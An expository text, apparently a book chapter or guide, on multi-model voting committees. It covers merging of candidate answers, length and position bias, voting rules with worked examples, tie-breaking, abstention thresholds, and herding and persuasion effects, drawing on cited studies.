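If each voter picks one candidate, another option is to vote on the separate wordings and merge them afterwards by adding up their votes. Anyone can then see how the merging affects the result. The drawbacks are that voters have to read a longer list and whoever merges can see which groupings would change the winner.

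### The power of the editor

The table shows the results of the sleep-study vote under four merging decisions, assuming each model votes for the entry containing the point it prefers.

| Answers merged | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | A's wording 1, B's 1, E's 1, Y 2, Z 0 | Y wins |
| A and B | A and B's entry 2, E's 1, Y 2, Z 0 | Tie |
| A, B and E | X 3, Y 2, Z 0 | X wins |
| A, B, C and E | Combined entry 5, Z 0 | Unanimous but vague |

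A single model that merges the proposals can therefore decide the outcome without voting. The risk is greater if that model also proposed a candidate. If Model C, which proposed Y, does the merging, Y would benefit from the three wordings of X being left separate. Model C might leave them separate without any strategy, just by drawing finer distinctions between other models' answers than a neutral reader would.

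Giving the job to a model outside the committee removes that stake, and hiding which model wrote each proposal also helps. Requiring several judges to agree is another safeguard. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, train several versions of one model and group two answers only if every version classifies them as equivalent. A committee could apply the same rule to its members. This would leave more duplicates, but they do less harm than merging answers that differ.

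The editor also chooses the wording of each entry, either by keeping one of the original texts or by writing a new one. Ahmed and Elafifi keep the text whose embedding is closest on average to the rest of its group. An original text can't misrepresent its own author, though it may leave out something that the other authors said. An editor who instead combines all three versions of X might write, "Twenty volunteers are too few to show an effect, because one or two unusual sleepers could swing the result." X now includes an argument, while Y still only states that there is no control group. Some voters might choose X because it is better argued.

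Whatever wording the editor picks, the catalogue needs a record of every original answer, its author and the candidate it went into. A, B and E all proposed X, so its three votes are all self-votes, and the only outside vote in the committee is D's vote for Y. If the editor kept A's wording and listed only A as the author of X, the votes from B and E would look like outside votes. The record also determines who may vote for X if the committee restricts self-votes, and it lets people check the merging later and undo it if they disagree.

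### Length and order

Longer entries tend to win. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models summarised 200 articles. Each AI judge compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, making 2,400 judgements. On average the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the winner was only 13 or 14 words longer than the loser.

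The longer summaries may simply have been better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with a test on 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, with extra elaboration but no new facts. Three judges preferred the padded version, with bias scores of 0.40, 0.44 and 0.24, where zero means no preference. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was cut to about 40% of its length. The judges chose the complete one in 100%, 88% and 100% of cases. So they notice missing content, but they also reward padding. Editing all the candidates to a similar length would reduce the bias toward padding, as long as the editor doesn't cut anything that matters.

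The order of the list matters too, though how much depends on the model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts, seeing each pair in both orders. The order decided the choice in 8% to 84% of pairs, depending on the run, with a median of 40%. People are also affected by order, and in a comparison in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), humans choosing independently showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did.

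Position bias seems to get worse as lists get longer. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from up to 160 options, with the correct ones spread evenly through the list. As the list grew, the models' choices moved towards the top. The paper also tested reversed numbering, with the highest numbers first, and concluded that the models were reacting to the order and not to the labels.

Earlier results were less clear. In *LLM Voting* (2024), models voted on 24 projects, and neither LLaMA-2 nor GPT-4 consistently favoured the top of the list. Reversing the list changed LLaMA-2's ranking so much that it had a slightly negative correlation with the original. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but changing the projects' ID numbers moved its lowest-ranked projects up.

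Since models differ, it makes sense to test each voter for position bias before relying on it. A committee can easily copy the design in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions with known answers and puts the correct option first every time, then second every time, and so on. Any change in the score is due to position. A committee can also show each voter the catalogue in a different order, so that no candidate is always at the top. With only five voters, this spreads the advantage among more candidates but doesn't remove it.

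Changing the order of the options can also show which votes are more likely to be right. *RE-PRESENT* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two groups of five models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. When no more than three models agreed on an answer, all five answered two new versions of the question without seeing their earlier answers. One version reversed the options, and the other kept only the two leading options. In the group of smaller models, answers that stayed the same after the reversal were right 53.6% of the time, while answers that changed had originally been right only 27.6% of the time.

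Xiong and colleagues then combined the probabilities that the models gave each option across all the versions. Average accuracy rose from 80.3% to 81.5% for the smaller models and from 86.7% to 87.5% for the larger ones. These gains are small because most questions weren't in dispute. On the disputed ones, accuracy rose by about four points in both groups. Asking again without changing the options helped much less, so the gains probably didn't come only from the extra attempts.

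The sleep-study vote was three to two, close enough to repeat with the catalogue in reverse order. Xiong and colleagues did not test open-ended questions, but a catalogue is just as easy to reverse. If a model switches from X to Y when Y comes first, its vote is weak evidence for either.

### Candidates that are hard to select

A correct answer can be on the list and still have little chance of winning. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, studied this with a small model that wrote up to 16 answers per question and a second model, the selector, that picked one. They split the final accuracy into two parts:

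$$\text{final accuracy} = \text{coverage} \times \text{conversion}$$

Coverage here counts only readable correct answers. Conversion is the share of covered questions on which the selector picks a correct answer. Ma and colleagues then repaired the candidates by completing unfinished answers, putting them in the required format, and removing duplicates and leftover instructions. They also tried giving the selector 16 candidates instead of eight.

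| Test | Coverage | Conversion | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science), before repair | 19.2% | 29.0% | 5.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, after repair | 45.5% | 42.2% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects), before repair | 40.7% | 58.0% | 23.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, after repair | 47.7% | 47.8% | 22.8% |
| GSM8K (maths), repaired, 8 candidates | 63.9% | 56.8% | 36.3% |
| GSM8K, repaired, 16 candidates | 82.5% | 40.0% | 33.0% |

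The GPQA improvement is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25% and the repaired system was still below that. The original system scored far lower largely because many of its answers didn't name an option. Part of the improvement may also come from extra attempts, since the repair step had the model write four more completions. In a separate test on GPQA, a simpler fix worked at least as well. Forcing the model to write in the required format from the start scored 29.8%, against 23.2% for repair. Proposers in a committee can likewise follow a common template, so that the editor doesn't have to rewrite their answers.

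Format affected the selector even when every answer was readable. Ma and colleagues changed only the words that introduced the final choice, from "Final answer" to "Option" followed by the letter. This altered 9.9% of the selections, but overall accuracy barely changed because the alterations helped about as often as they hurt. Such effects cancel out across hundreds of questions, but they can change the result when a committee votes once on a single question.

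All these tests used small models and questions whose answers were numbers or letters. Stronger models follow formatting instructions more reliably, so they probably lose fewer answers this way. The last two rows of the table are more relevant to a catalogue. Doubling the number of candidates added many correct answers, but the selector became so much worse at finding them that final accuracy fell.

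This is a reason to shorten a long catalogue before the vote, but every cut risks removing the best answer. Automatic scoring doesn't avoid the problem of presentation either. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models, which score answers during AI training, are also sensitive to the order of options. Keeping only the candidates that several models proposed needs no further judgement, but in the sleep study it would remove Y and Z, which were each proposed by only one model, and leave X as the only option. Model D could then not switch its support from Z to Y.

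## Voting on the catalogue

In the sleep-study vote, each model named one candidate, and X (the sample is too small) beat Y (there is no control group) by three votes to two. X was the first choice of most voters, so it would also have won an instant runoff or a series of head-to-head votes. When no candidate has a majority, the result can depend on the voting rule.

### One set of rankings, different winners

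Suppose the researcher accepts the criticism and asks the same five models for the best single change to the plan. Merging leaves three candidates:

- P: recruit forty volunteers instead of twenty.
- Q: keep the twenty volunteers, but have ten of them go without the app.
- R: recruit ten more people, who go without the app.

Models A and B rank these P, R, Q from best to worst. Models C and D rank them Q, R, P, and model E ranks them R, P, Q. R adds some people and a control group, so every model that doesn't rank it first ranks it second.

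The table shows what a model returns under each rule and the result for these five opinions. In approval voting, each model approves its top two. In cumulative voting, each gives 15 points to its favourite and 10 to its second choice.

| Rule | Model A's ballot | How to count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | One vote for the named candidate | P 2, Q 2, R 1 (tie) |
| Approval | P, R | One vote for every candidate named | R 5, P 3, Q 2 |
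| Borda | P, R, Q | Two points for first place, one for second, none for third | R 6, P 5, Q 4 |
| Instant-runoff | P, R, Q | Eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices, pass its ballots on, repeat | P beats Q by 3 to 2 |
| Cumulative | P=15, R=10, Q=0 | Add up the points | R 55, P 40, Q 30 |
| Pairwise | P over R, P over Q, R over Q | One point for each rival beaten, half for a tie | R 2, P 1, Q 0 |

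The pairwise rule in the table is Copeland's method. A model can fill in its ballot by comparing two candidates at a time, or the program can derive the comparisons from a full ranking.

Instant-runoff voting eliminates R first because only model E ranks R at the top. E's ballot then transfers to P, which beats Q and wins the election. But three of the five models (C, D and E) prefer R to P, so R would have beaten P in a direct vote.

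The results of approval and cumulative voting also depend on how each model turns its opinion into a ballot. If the five models approve only their favourites, P and Q tie, and if they approve everything, all three candidates tie. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tactical voting, avoids this ambiguity by defining an honest approval ballot as the top half of a voter's ranking, rounded up, so two of the three candidates here. In the cumulative vote, R wins if each model gives its favourite 15 of its 25 points and its second choice the rest. If the favourite gets 20, P wins with 45 points, and Q and R get 40 each.

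### What each rule tends to favour

Plurality favours a candidate that one group of voters ranks first, however low the others rank it. Q ties for first place although three of the five models rank it last. Plurality also splits the vote between similar candidates.

Instant-runoff favours a candidate that has a solid group of first choices and can gain more from eliminated rivals. It tends to eliminate compromises early, so the second choices of A, B, C and D, which all went to R, never count.

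Borda and approval voting favour candidates that most voters find acceptable. Pairwise counting often does too, but a candidate that most voters rank first always wins a pairwise count, while it can lose a Borda count.

The researcher probably wants a compromise when choosing a plan, but a compromise may be a bad choice when explaining an accident. Suppose two models give road salt as the cause of a failed bolt, two give a manufacturing fault, and one answers only that a bolt failed. All four models with a detailed explanation can rank the vague answer second, because it is compatible with their own. The vague answer would then win under Borda for much the same reason as R, even though it doesn't explain why the bolt failed.

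Cumulative voting lets a model show how strongly it prefers one candidate to another, but ten points from one model may not represent the same strength of preference as ten points from another. A model that gives 25 points to one candidate and none to its rival has 25 times as much influence on the choice between them as a model that splits its points 13 to 12, and a tactical voter could exploit this.

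### Questions with an answer key

When questions have known answers, researchers can check which rule picks the right answer most often. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three forms of consensus. In each test, three copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, played different experts discussing a question. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then chose among the proposed answers. Under consensus, they kept revising one answer until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed to it.

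| Task | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder mixed subjects) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multi-step yes/no questions) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, which is scored by overlap with the right answer. The voting averages leave out approval voting, which often failed to produce a winner. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks, where voting scored 13.2 points higher on average. But almost all of that lead comes from SQuAD and MuSR, and there was no real difference on StrategyQA.

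Consensus groups also talked for fewer rounds than voting groups, 1.42 on average compared with 3.38, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decision rule. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy. Having every agent draft its own answer first raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. The largest gain, 7.4 points, came from banning discussion and showing the agents only each other's latest answers, which is close to how propose-then-vote works. Kaesberg's earlier thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2024), also tested having one agent judge the answers and found that this worked better than consensus on logic problems.

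Later comparisons make the recommendation look less general. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested three-agent groups on 264 yes/no questions about Japanese law. The table compares these groups with self-consistency, which here means a simple count of three answers from one model.

| Model | Self-consistency | Ranked voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 80.7% | 84.8% | 88.5% |
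| Qwen3-32B | 90.0% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1% | 68.5% | 64.5% |

Consensus beat voting for the two larger models and lost to it for the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that small models switch to each other's answers too easily, while large ones correct each other's mistakes. That is plausible, but two models of each size are weak evidence. For the best and the worst of the four models, the simple count beat both kinds of group.

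Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, applied several stopping rules to the same debates, so that differences in the discussion couldn't affect the comparison. Stopping at the first majority worked best overall on yes/no questions from StrategyQA. With five agents and four options, waiting for unanimity worked best for some groups. On questions about contracts, a single model often did better than any of the groups. The best rule therefore seems to depend on the number of options and voters as well as on the subject.

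Ranked ballots can improve self-consistency too. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) had a model answer each question eight times, ranking several possible answers each time. They combined the rankings using instant-runoff, Borda or mean reciprocal rank. Mean reciprocal rank gives a candidate 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, then averages the points. It puts more weight on first place than Borda does. In the example above, P wins under this rule with 0.63, against 0.60 for both Q and R.

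Across six tasks, the best of the three rules beat an ordinary count by 5.3 percentage points for GPT-3.5, but by only 0.5 points for the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Both models are old, and the gain may be even smaller for current ones. Some of the improvement may also come from the prompt rather than the voting rule. On one task, the ranked method beat the ordinary count even when each response listed only one answer, in which case both methods count votes the same way.

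### Questions without an answer key

Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how often the rules disagree and how stable their results are. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) measures both using four AI tutors that had to agree on one reply to a student. One tutor broke the task into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one offered encouragement and one asked the student to reflect. The students were simulated, with six personalities ranging from an overconfident student to an easily frustrated beginner.

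Each tutor proposed a reply. The tutors then commented on all four proposals without seeing who wrote them, cast a trial vote, revised their own proposals and voted again. If the second vote was tied, they reviewed the tied proposals and voted once more. A fixed order of roles settled any remaining tie, with the step-by-step tutor first and the reflection tutor last.

Qiu and Gill compared four voting rules (plurality, Borda, cumulative and approval) with a single tutor. They ran 40 tasks with each of the six students under each of these five conditions, for a total of 1,200 interactions of up to three turns each.

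| Rule | Net share of votes or points that moved | Turns in which the leader changed | Final votes settled by the fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 41% | 70% | 10% |
| Borda | 20% | 59% | 5% |
| Cumulative | 8% | 56% | 3% |
| Approval | 36% | 64% | 14% |

Under every rule, the proposal that led the trial vote lost the final vote more than half the time. Qiu and Gill take this as evidence that discussion matters. In one example, about the right word for height above sea level, the misconception tutor led the trial vote with 34 of the 100 points. After the revisions, a net shift of 13 points let the reflection tutor win with 35.

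However, if all four proposals had an equal chance of winning and the two votes were unrelated, the leader would change 75% of the time. The rates in the table aren't far below that. The study has no condition in which the tutors vote twice on unchanged proposals, so it is unclear how many changes come from better proposals and how many from inconsistent voting.

The kind of reply that won also depended on the voting rule. The reflection tutor won 48% of turns under cumulative voting but 19% under Borda. No rule was clearly best for the students. Approval voting improved their answers the most on science questions but the least on programming tasks, where Borda improved them the most. The samples were small (about 60 science and 38 programming interactions per condition), and AI models played the students and marked their work.

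*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) used AI agents to represent 77 Chicago communities in votes on transport policies. Instant-runoff voting and a ballot limited to five approvals gave similar results, while unlimited approval gave more scattered ones.

Human ratings can partly replace an answer key. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise voting to choose among eight translations of the same text. An AI judge compared every pair in both orders, and each translation's score was its wins minus its losses. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the winner matched the human raters' favourite for 20% of Chinese texts and 36% of Russian ones, compared with 12.5% for random choice. Specialised programs that scored each translation separately picked the favourite for at most 18% of texts.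 Those programs differ from the judge in more than the voting rule, so pairwise voting may not explain the whole gap.

Reversing the order of a pair changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict in 10% to 14% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in about half. Comparing both orders is therefore worthwhile, but it takes 56 comparisons for eight candidates and 240 for sixteen. Wu and colleagues cut the 240 to 142 by holding a tournament within each of two groups of eight, then comparing each group's winner with every member of the other group.

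Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three voters rank the candidates P, Q, R; Q, R, P; and R, P, Q, then P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each by two to one. Copeland's method gives all three the same score, so a pairwise vote still needs a tie-break.

### Protecting a minority

For some questions without an answer key, the aim is a statement that nobody strongly rejects. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that majority rules are poorly suited to finding one. They propose giving groups of voters a veto in proportion to their size. A group that makes up a share $s$ of the voters can block a candidate if all its members prefer more than a fraction $1 - s$ of the candidates to that one.

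In the example, models C and D make up 40% of the committee, so they can block a candidate if they both prefer more than 60% of the list to it. They both rank Q and R above P, and those two candidates make up 67% of the list, so C and D can block P. Models A, B and E can block Q in the same way, but no group can block R.

Chooi and colleagues tested this idea on simulated populations and found that plurality and Schulze's method could choose statements that a sizeable minority would block. They also give an example against clone-proof rules, in which an AI system writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slim majority prefers the insult. A clone-proof rule such as Schulze's treats the neutral statements as one option, so the insult wins. Under the veto rule, the 99 neutral statements each count separately, and even 2% of voters can block the insult.

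Merging duplicates would remove this protection. With two entries left, a minority of 49% prefers only half the list to the insult, which is not enough to block it. A committee that wants a proportional veto should therefore weight each entry by the number of proposals merged into it.

### Ties and unusable ballots

Small committees often tie, particularly if they have an even number of voters. Approval voting can also cause ties because models can approve every candidate. In Kaesberg and colleagues' tests, approval voting failed to produce a winner 59% of the time, mainly for this reason. Limiting the number of approvals makes such ties less likely.

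Ranked ballots produce fewer ties because they contain more information. For Llama 3 8B on a set of commonsense questions, Wang, Wang and Huang found ties in 5.1% of ordinary counts, 4.4% of Borda counts, 3.8% of instant runoffs and 2.3% of counts by mean reciprocal rank. Instant runoff can also tie before the last round. If five models each rank a different candidate first, the count must start by eliminating one of those candidates arbitrarily.

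When P and Q tie under plurality, the committee can vote again on those two, or discuss them first. If it has rankings, it can use them to compare P and Q without another vote, and P wins by three to two. It can also break the tie with a random draw, which is fair but may give a different result next time, or with a fixed order, which always gives the same result but builds in a preference, as Qiu and Gill acknowledge about their ranking of the tutors. The committee should choose its tie-breaking method before anyone sees the votes. The researcher may find it more useful to know that P and Q tied than to receive one of them as the winner.

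Models also return ballots that a program can't use, such as a ranking with a candidate missing or points that total 27 instead of 25. Qiu and Gill try to prevent this by prompting for one short line in an exact format, with no explanation. If a ballot is still invalid, the program can request a new one, but it shouldn't guess at a correction.

Dropping a ballot can change the result. If model E's ballot in the sleep-study vote were invalid, X and Y would tie at two votes each. The result can also depend on whether a majority means more than half of all voters or more than half of the valid ballots. In Bilgin and colleagues' comparison, the entropy rule described below ignored invalid answers, while the unanimity rule required every answer to be valid. They think this explains a difference in accuracy between the two rules on StrategyQA.

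An abstention differs from an invalid ballot because the model has interpreted the question correctly and declined to choose. Offering both "I can't tell" and "none of these is good enough" as abstentions is useful. Several votes for the second would suggest that the catalogue lacks a good answer and that the committee should collect more proposals. Without that option, a model that identified the sleep study as too short, when the catalogue didn't list this weakness, would have to vote for one it rated as minor.

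### Declaring no winner

A committee can also refuse to name a winner unless one candidate gets enough votes. Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, studied this with many copies of one model. If $C$ is the share of questions on which the group agrees on the right answer and $I$ the share on which it agrees on a wrong one, then

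$$\text{accuracy} = C, \qquad \text{yield} = C + I, \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{C}{C + I}$$

Suppose a committee names a winner for all 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its accuracy and trust are both 70%. With a stricter threshold, it might name 50 right answers and 5 wrong ones and leave 45 questions unanswered. Accuracy falls to 50%, but trust rises to 91%. A higher threshold can never increase accuracy or yield, so raising it only makes sense if a missing answer does less harm than a wrong one.

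When 50 copies of Llama 3 70B did multiplication problems without showing their work, stricter thresholds raised trust from 61% to 88%. Trust rose from 70% to 93% in another test, where a smaller model read 500 notes about heart surgery patients and reported how badly a heart valve leaked.

A threshold can't catch a mistake that most of the voters share. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues also limit their analysis to questions with a single correct answer, so a high vote share in an open-ended vote shows strong agreement, but not that the winner is right.

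Instead of looking only at the leader, Bilgin and colleagues measure how scattered the votes are. If candidate $c$ has a share $p_c$ of the votes, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the votes are spread evenly. The debate stops once $H$ falls below $H_{\max}(1 - e^{-0.14n})$, where $n$ is the number of agents and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy for the number of options. For the sleep-study vote, the threshold is 0.80. The three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97, so the models would have to continue. They could stop if the split were four to one, which has an entropy of 0.72.

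Bilgin and colleagues found that this rule was generally the most accurate of those they compared on ten-option questions with seven agents. But a vote can have low entropy without a clear lead. With seven agents and four options, the rule accepts a 4–3 vote and rejects a 4–2–1 vote, even though the leader is ahead by one vote in the first and two in the second. A committee that needs a clear winner should probably also require a minimum lead.

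### Long catalogues

Borda, instant-runoff and mean reciprocal rank all need rankings, and models can't reliably rank a long list in one go. In *RLPO* (2026), a model trained to rank product reviews became much worse when the list grew from 10 reviews to 20 or 30. At 50, it often left reviews out of the ranking. Another model, which scored each review separately, handled longer lists better because it never had to read the whole list.

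If a committee counts the candidates a model left out of its ranking as last, it penalises them for the model's error. It could instead share the unused Borda points equally among them. For example, if a model ranks only 30 of 50 candidates, its first choice gets 49 points and its thirtieth gets 20. The other 20 candidates would each get 9.5 points, the average of the remaining scores from 19 down to 0.

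Position bias can distort complete rankings too, as Bito, Ren and He note in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026). One remedy, discussed in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026), is to shuffle the list several times, have the model rank it each time, and find the ranking that disagrees least with all the results. Rankings of shorter, overlapping lists can also contradict each other. *ListK* (2026), a system for sorting large collections with language models, forces such rankings to be consistent. According to the paper, combining them more carefully would be better but would take many more calls to the model.

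Shortening the list first is usually easier. A committee could do this with approval ballots, as HybridQuestion did, or by scoring each candidate separately, and then rank the ten or so that remain. The first stage needs a generous cut-off, because a candidate like R, with few first choices and many second ones, would pass an approval vote but could easily be eliminated if each model named only its favourite.

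## What the voters are allowed to see

In the sleep-study vote, each model saw only the three candidates. The researcher could also have shown the models which model proposed each candidate, how the others were voting, or the arguments for each candidate. Any of this could help a model vote well, for example by revealing a problem it had missed. It could also lead a model to favour its own answer or follow the others.

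### Names and running tallies

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of showing voters who wrote each answer and the current vote tally. Four models answered questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. At each step, a model could write a new answer, which restarted the voting, or vote for an existing one. The model that wrote the winning answer then read the other answers and the voters' comments, and wrote the final response.

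Normally the voters saw labels such as "agent1" instead of the models' names, and they didn't see earlier votes. In one variation they saw the real names. In another they saw the votes so far and the reasons given for them.

| What voters saw | Measure | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' names | GPT-5's votes that went to its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Authors' names | Questions on which GPT-5's answer won | 29.8% | 40.9% |
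| Authors' names | Questions that ended in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Votes so far | Questions on which the first answer to get a vote won | 54.1% | 67.8% |

Showing names increased self-voting for three of the four models. There were 46 ties when names were shown, and in 43 of them at least two models had voted for themselves, compared with 22 such ties when names were hidden. Some of these ties may matter less than they seem to, because the procedure doesn't merge answers. Four models that all choose option A can still tie if each votes for its own explanation.

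These questions have an answer key, and some of the self-votes were correct. GPT-5 got 84.8% of the questions right when working alone, and a model with the right answer should vote for it, so a self-vote rate of 81.0% is not by itself evidence of bias. The rise to 88.4% is stronger evidence because the questions and models stayed the same. Distinguishing a biased self-vote from a deserved one requires comparing it with other judges' opinions of the same answer.

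With names and votes hidden, the committee answered 87.4% of the 198 questions correctly, although at least one model had the right answer on 95.5%. At least one model was right on 16 of the 25 questions the committee missed. On 11 of those 16, only one model was right, so the other three would have had to give up their own answers for the committee to answer correctly. The committee's lead over its best member, Gemini at 85.9%, was not statistically significant. Tian and colleagues measured how showing names and tallies changed the voting, but not whether it changed the committee's accuracy.

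### Following the count

Suppose the sleep-study models vote one at a time and can see the tally. If C and D vote first, Y (no control group) leads two to none. Model E proposed X (the sample is too small), but if it takes the early lead as a sign that Y is better and switches, Y wins three to two. If A and B had voted first, E would have seen X in the lead and X would have won. The order of voting can therefore change the result even if only one model follows the early lead.

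In the logs from Tian and colleagues' experiment, one model supported an answer partly because it "has already received the majority of votes". The advantage of getting the first vote grew most for GPT-5's answers, whose success rate after a first vote rose from 40% to 80%.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* describes a much larger experiment. AI agents chose four songs from a list of 48 titles, read the lyrics, and decided which to recommend. Some groups of 720 agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. In these groups, the first 30 agents' choices usually predicted the later choices better than the songs' popularity among agents who had chosen independently did. This was true of 12 of 13 models when the titles were in random order, and of all 13 when the most popular songs came first. More capable models were less susceptible.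 The result is a reason to collect all the votes before showing any of them, although a committee of five can't produce a cascade this large, and following the crowd is more reasonable for songs than for science questions.

Smaller models seem to respond to which side has more supporters. In an experiment in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models answered questions after seeing the answers of seven others. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, the smallest models adopted it 27.8% of the time. Two dissenters lowered that rate only to 25.2%, but four, a majority, lowered it to 3.5%. The largest models adopted the unanimous wrong answer 7.1% of the time, and their rate fell with each added dissenter. A lone model with the right answer is therefore unlikely to correct a committee of small models that can see each other's votes.

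### Herding without visible votes

Keeping the votes private doesn't prevent herding if the voters read each other's opinions first. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, studied groups of AI agents that had worked together on a task that went wrong. Each agent wrote a report on its own behaviour and that of the other agents, then voted privately on which agent or component had caused the failure. In some runs, the agents read a summary of all the reports before voting.

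The researchers tried this with three models on three sets of cases. Reading the summary made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations, with the range rising from 0% to 39% of cases without it to 30% to 79% with it. In cases from a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for two models and by 13 for the third. In the other two sets, it changed by about five points at most, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

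An oddity in the trading cases explains much of the damage. The firm's data included financial results from after the simulated date, which was harmless, but most of the reports mentioned it. Agents that voted without reading the reports usually named the real cause of the failure. After reading them, many agents kept the real cause on their ballots but added the analyst who had handled the odd data, and that analyst received as much support as the real cause.

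Something similar could happen in the sleep study. If all five answers mention the small sample in passing, a voter who reads about it five times may take it for the main weakness, even though none of the answers presents it that way.

Letting the agents question each other after reading the summary made them less unanimous, but in the trading cases they remained 17 to 35 points less accurate than agents that voted independently. Only agents that each wrote a report and then voted without reading the others' reports beat a single AI evaluator in all nine combinations. A committee could do the same by having each model write a private assessment of the candidates before it votes. All the agents in each run used the same model, so members of a committee of different models might follow one another less.

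*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) offers some evidence against herding. It repeated an earlier experiment in which a model was told how many others had chosen each option, but this time the model had to work out the others' views from a round-table discussion. The herding became much weaker or disappeared. The paper suggests that the bare counts had reminded models of classic psychology experiments, and that the models gave the expected response. This may not conflict with the results from *POIROT*, because the summary those agents read ended with something close to a tally, a list of the components that several agents had flagged.

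### Arguments for the candidates

An argument can contain information that a voter needs. For example, the answer "There is no control group" is more convincing with the explanation that people may sleep better after a month for reasons unrelated to the app. But a model can also give a good explanation for a wrong answer.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of seeing other models' answers from the effect of reading their arguments. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. When they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions. The copies changed their answers 37% of the time with no new information, 47% when shown the others' answers, and 51% when shown the others' answers and reasoning. So a large share of the changes that look like persuasion would probably have happened anyway. The same may be true of some of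 the changes of leader in Qiu and Gill's study of AI tutors.

Reading the others' arguments helped individual copies on the disputed questions, where they were right 45.9% of the time, compared with 42.2% after simply thinking again. But it did not improve the majority vote, which was right 77.35% of the time across all the questions in both conditions. Exchanging arguments also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that models process.

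In a second experiment, Hao et al. gave models a wrong answer from one colleague and varied the kind of support that came with it. The table shows how often each model adopted the answer.

| What the colleague provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that didn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
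| Plausible but wrong reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. This choice also makes the comparison between models unfair to GPT-4o, but plausible reasoning was the most effective support for all three models.

Tian and colleagues describe a question on which this may have led their committee to choose a wrong answer. The question was how many of six stars a telescope's instrument could detect. Claude correctly answered two, because the star Canopus is so bright that it would overload the detector. The other three models answered three, and Gemini's answer won. A voter praised its reasoning as the "most accurate and comprehensive" and credited Gemini with identifying the problem with Canopus, which Tian and colleagues say only Claude had done. On another question, seeing the other answers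 helped. Claude saw that the other models disagreed about the distance to a quasar, recalculated its own figure and got the right one, which then won.

An argument's tone can sway voters, as can its content. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) describes a case where two agents argued for a wrong answer in emotional language, three explained the right one neutrally, and the model making the decision chose the wrong answer. Some models also argue better than others. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) reports that turning on a model's step-by-step reasoning makes it both more persuasive and harder to persuade. In a mixed committee, such a model could influence several other models' votes.

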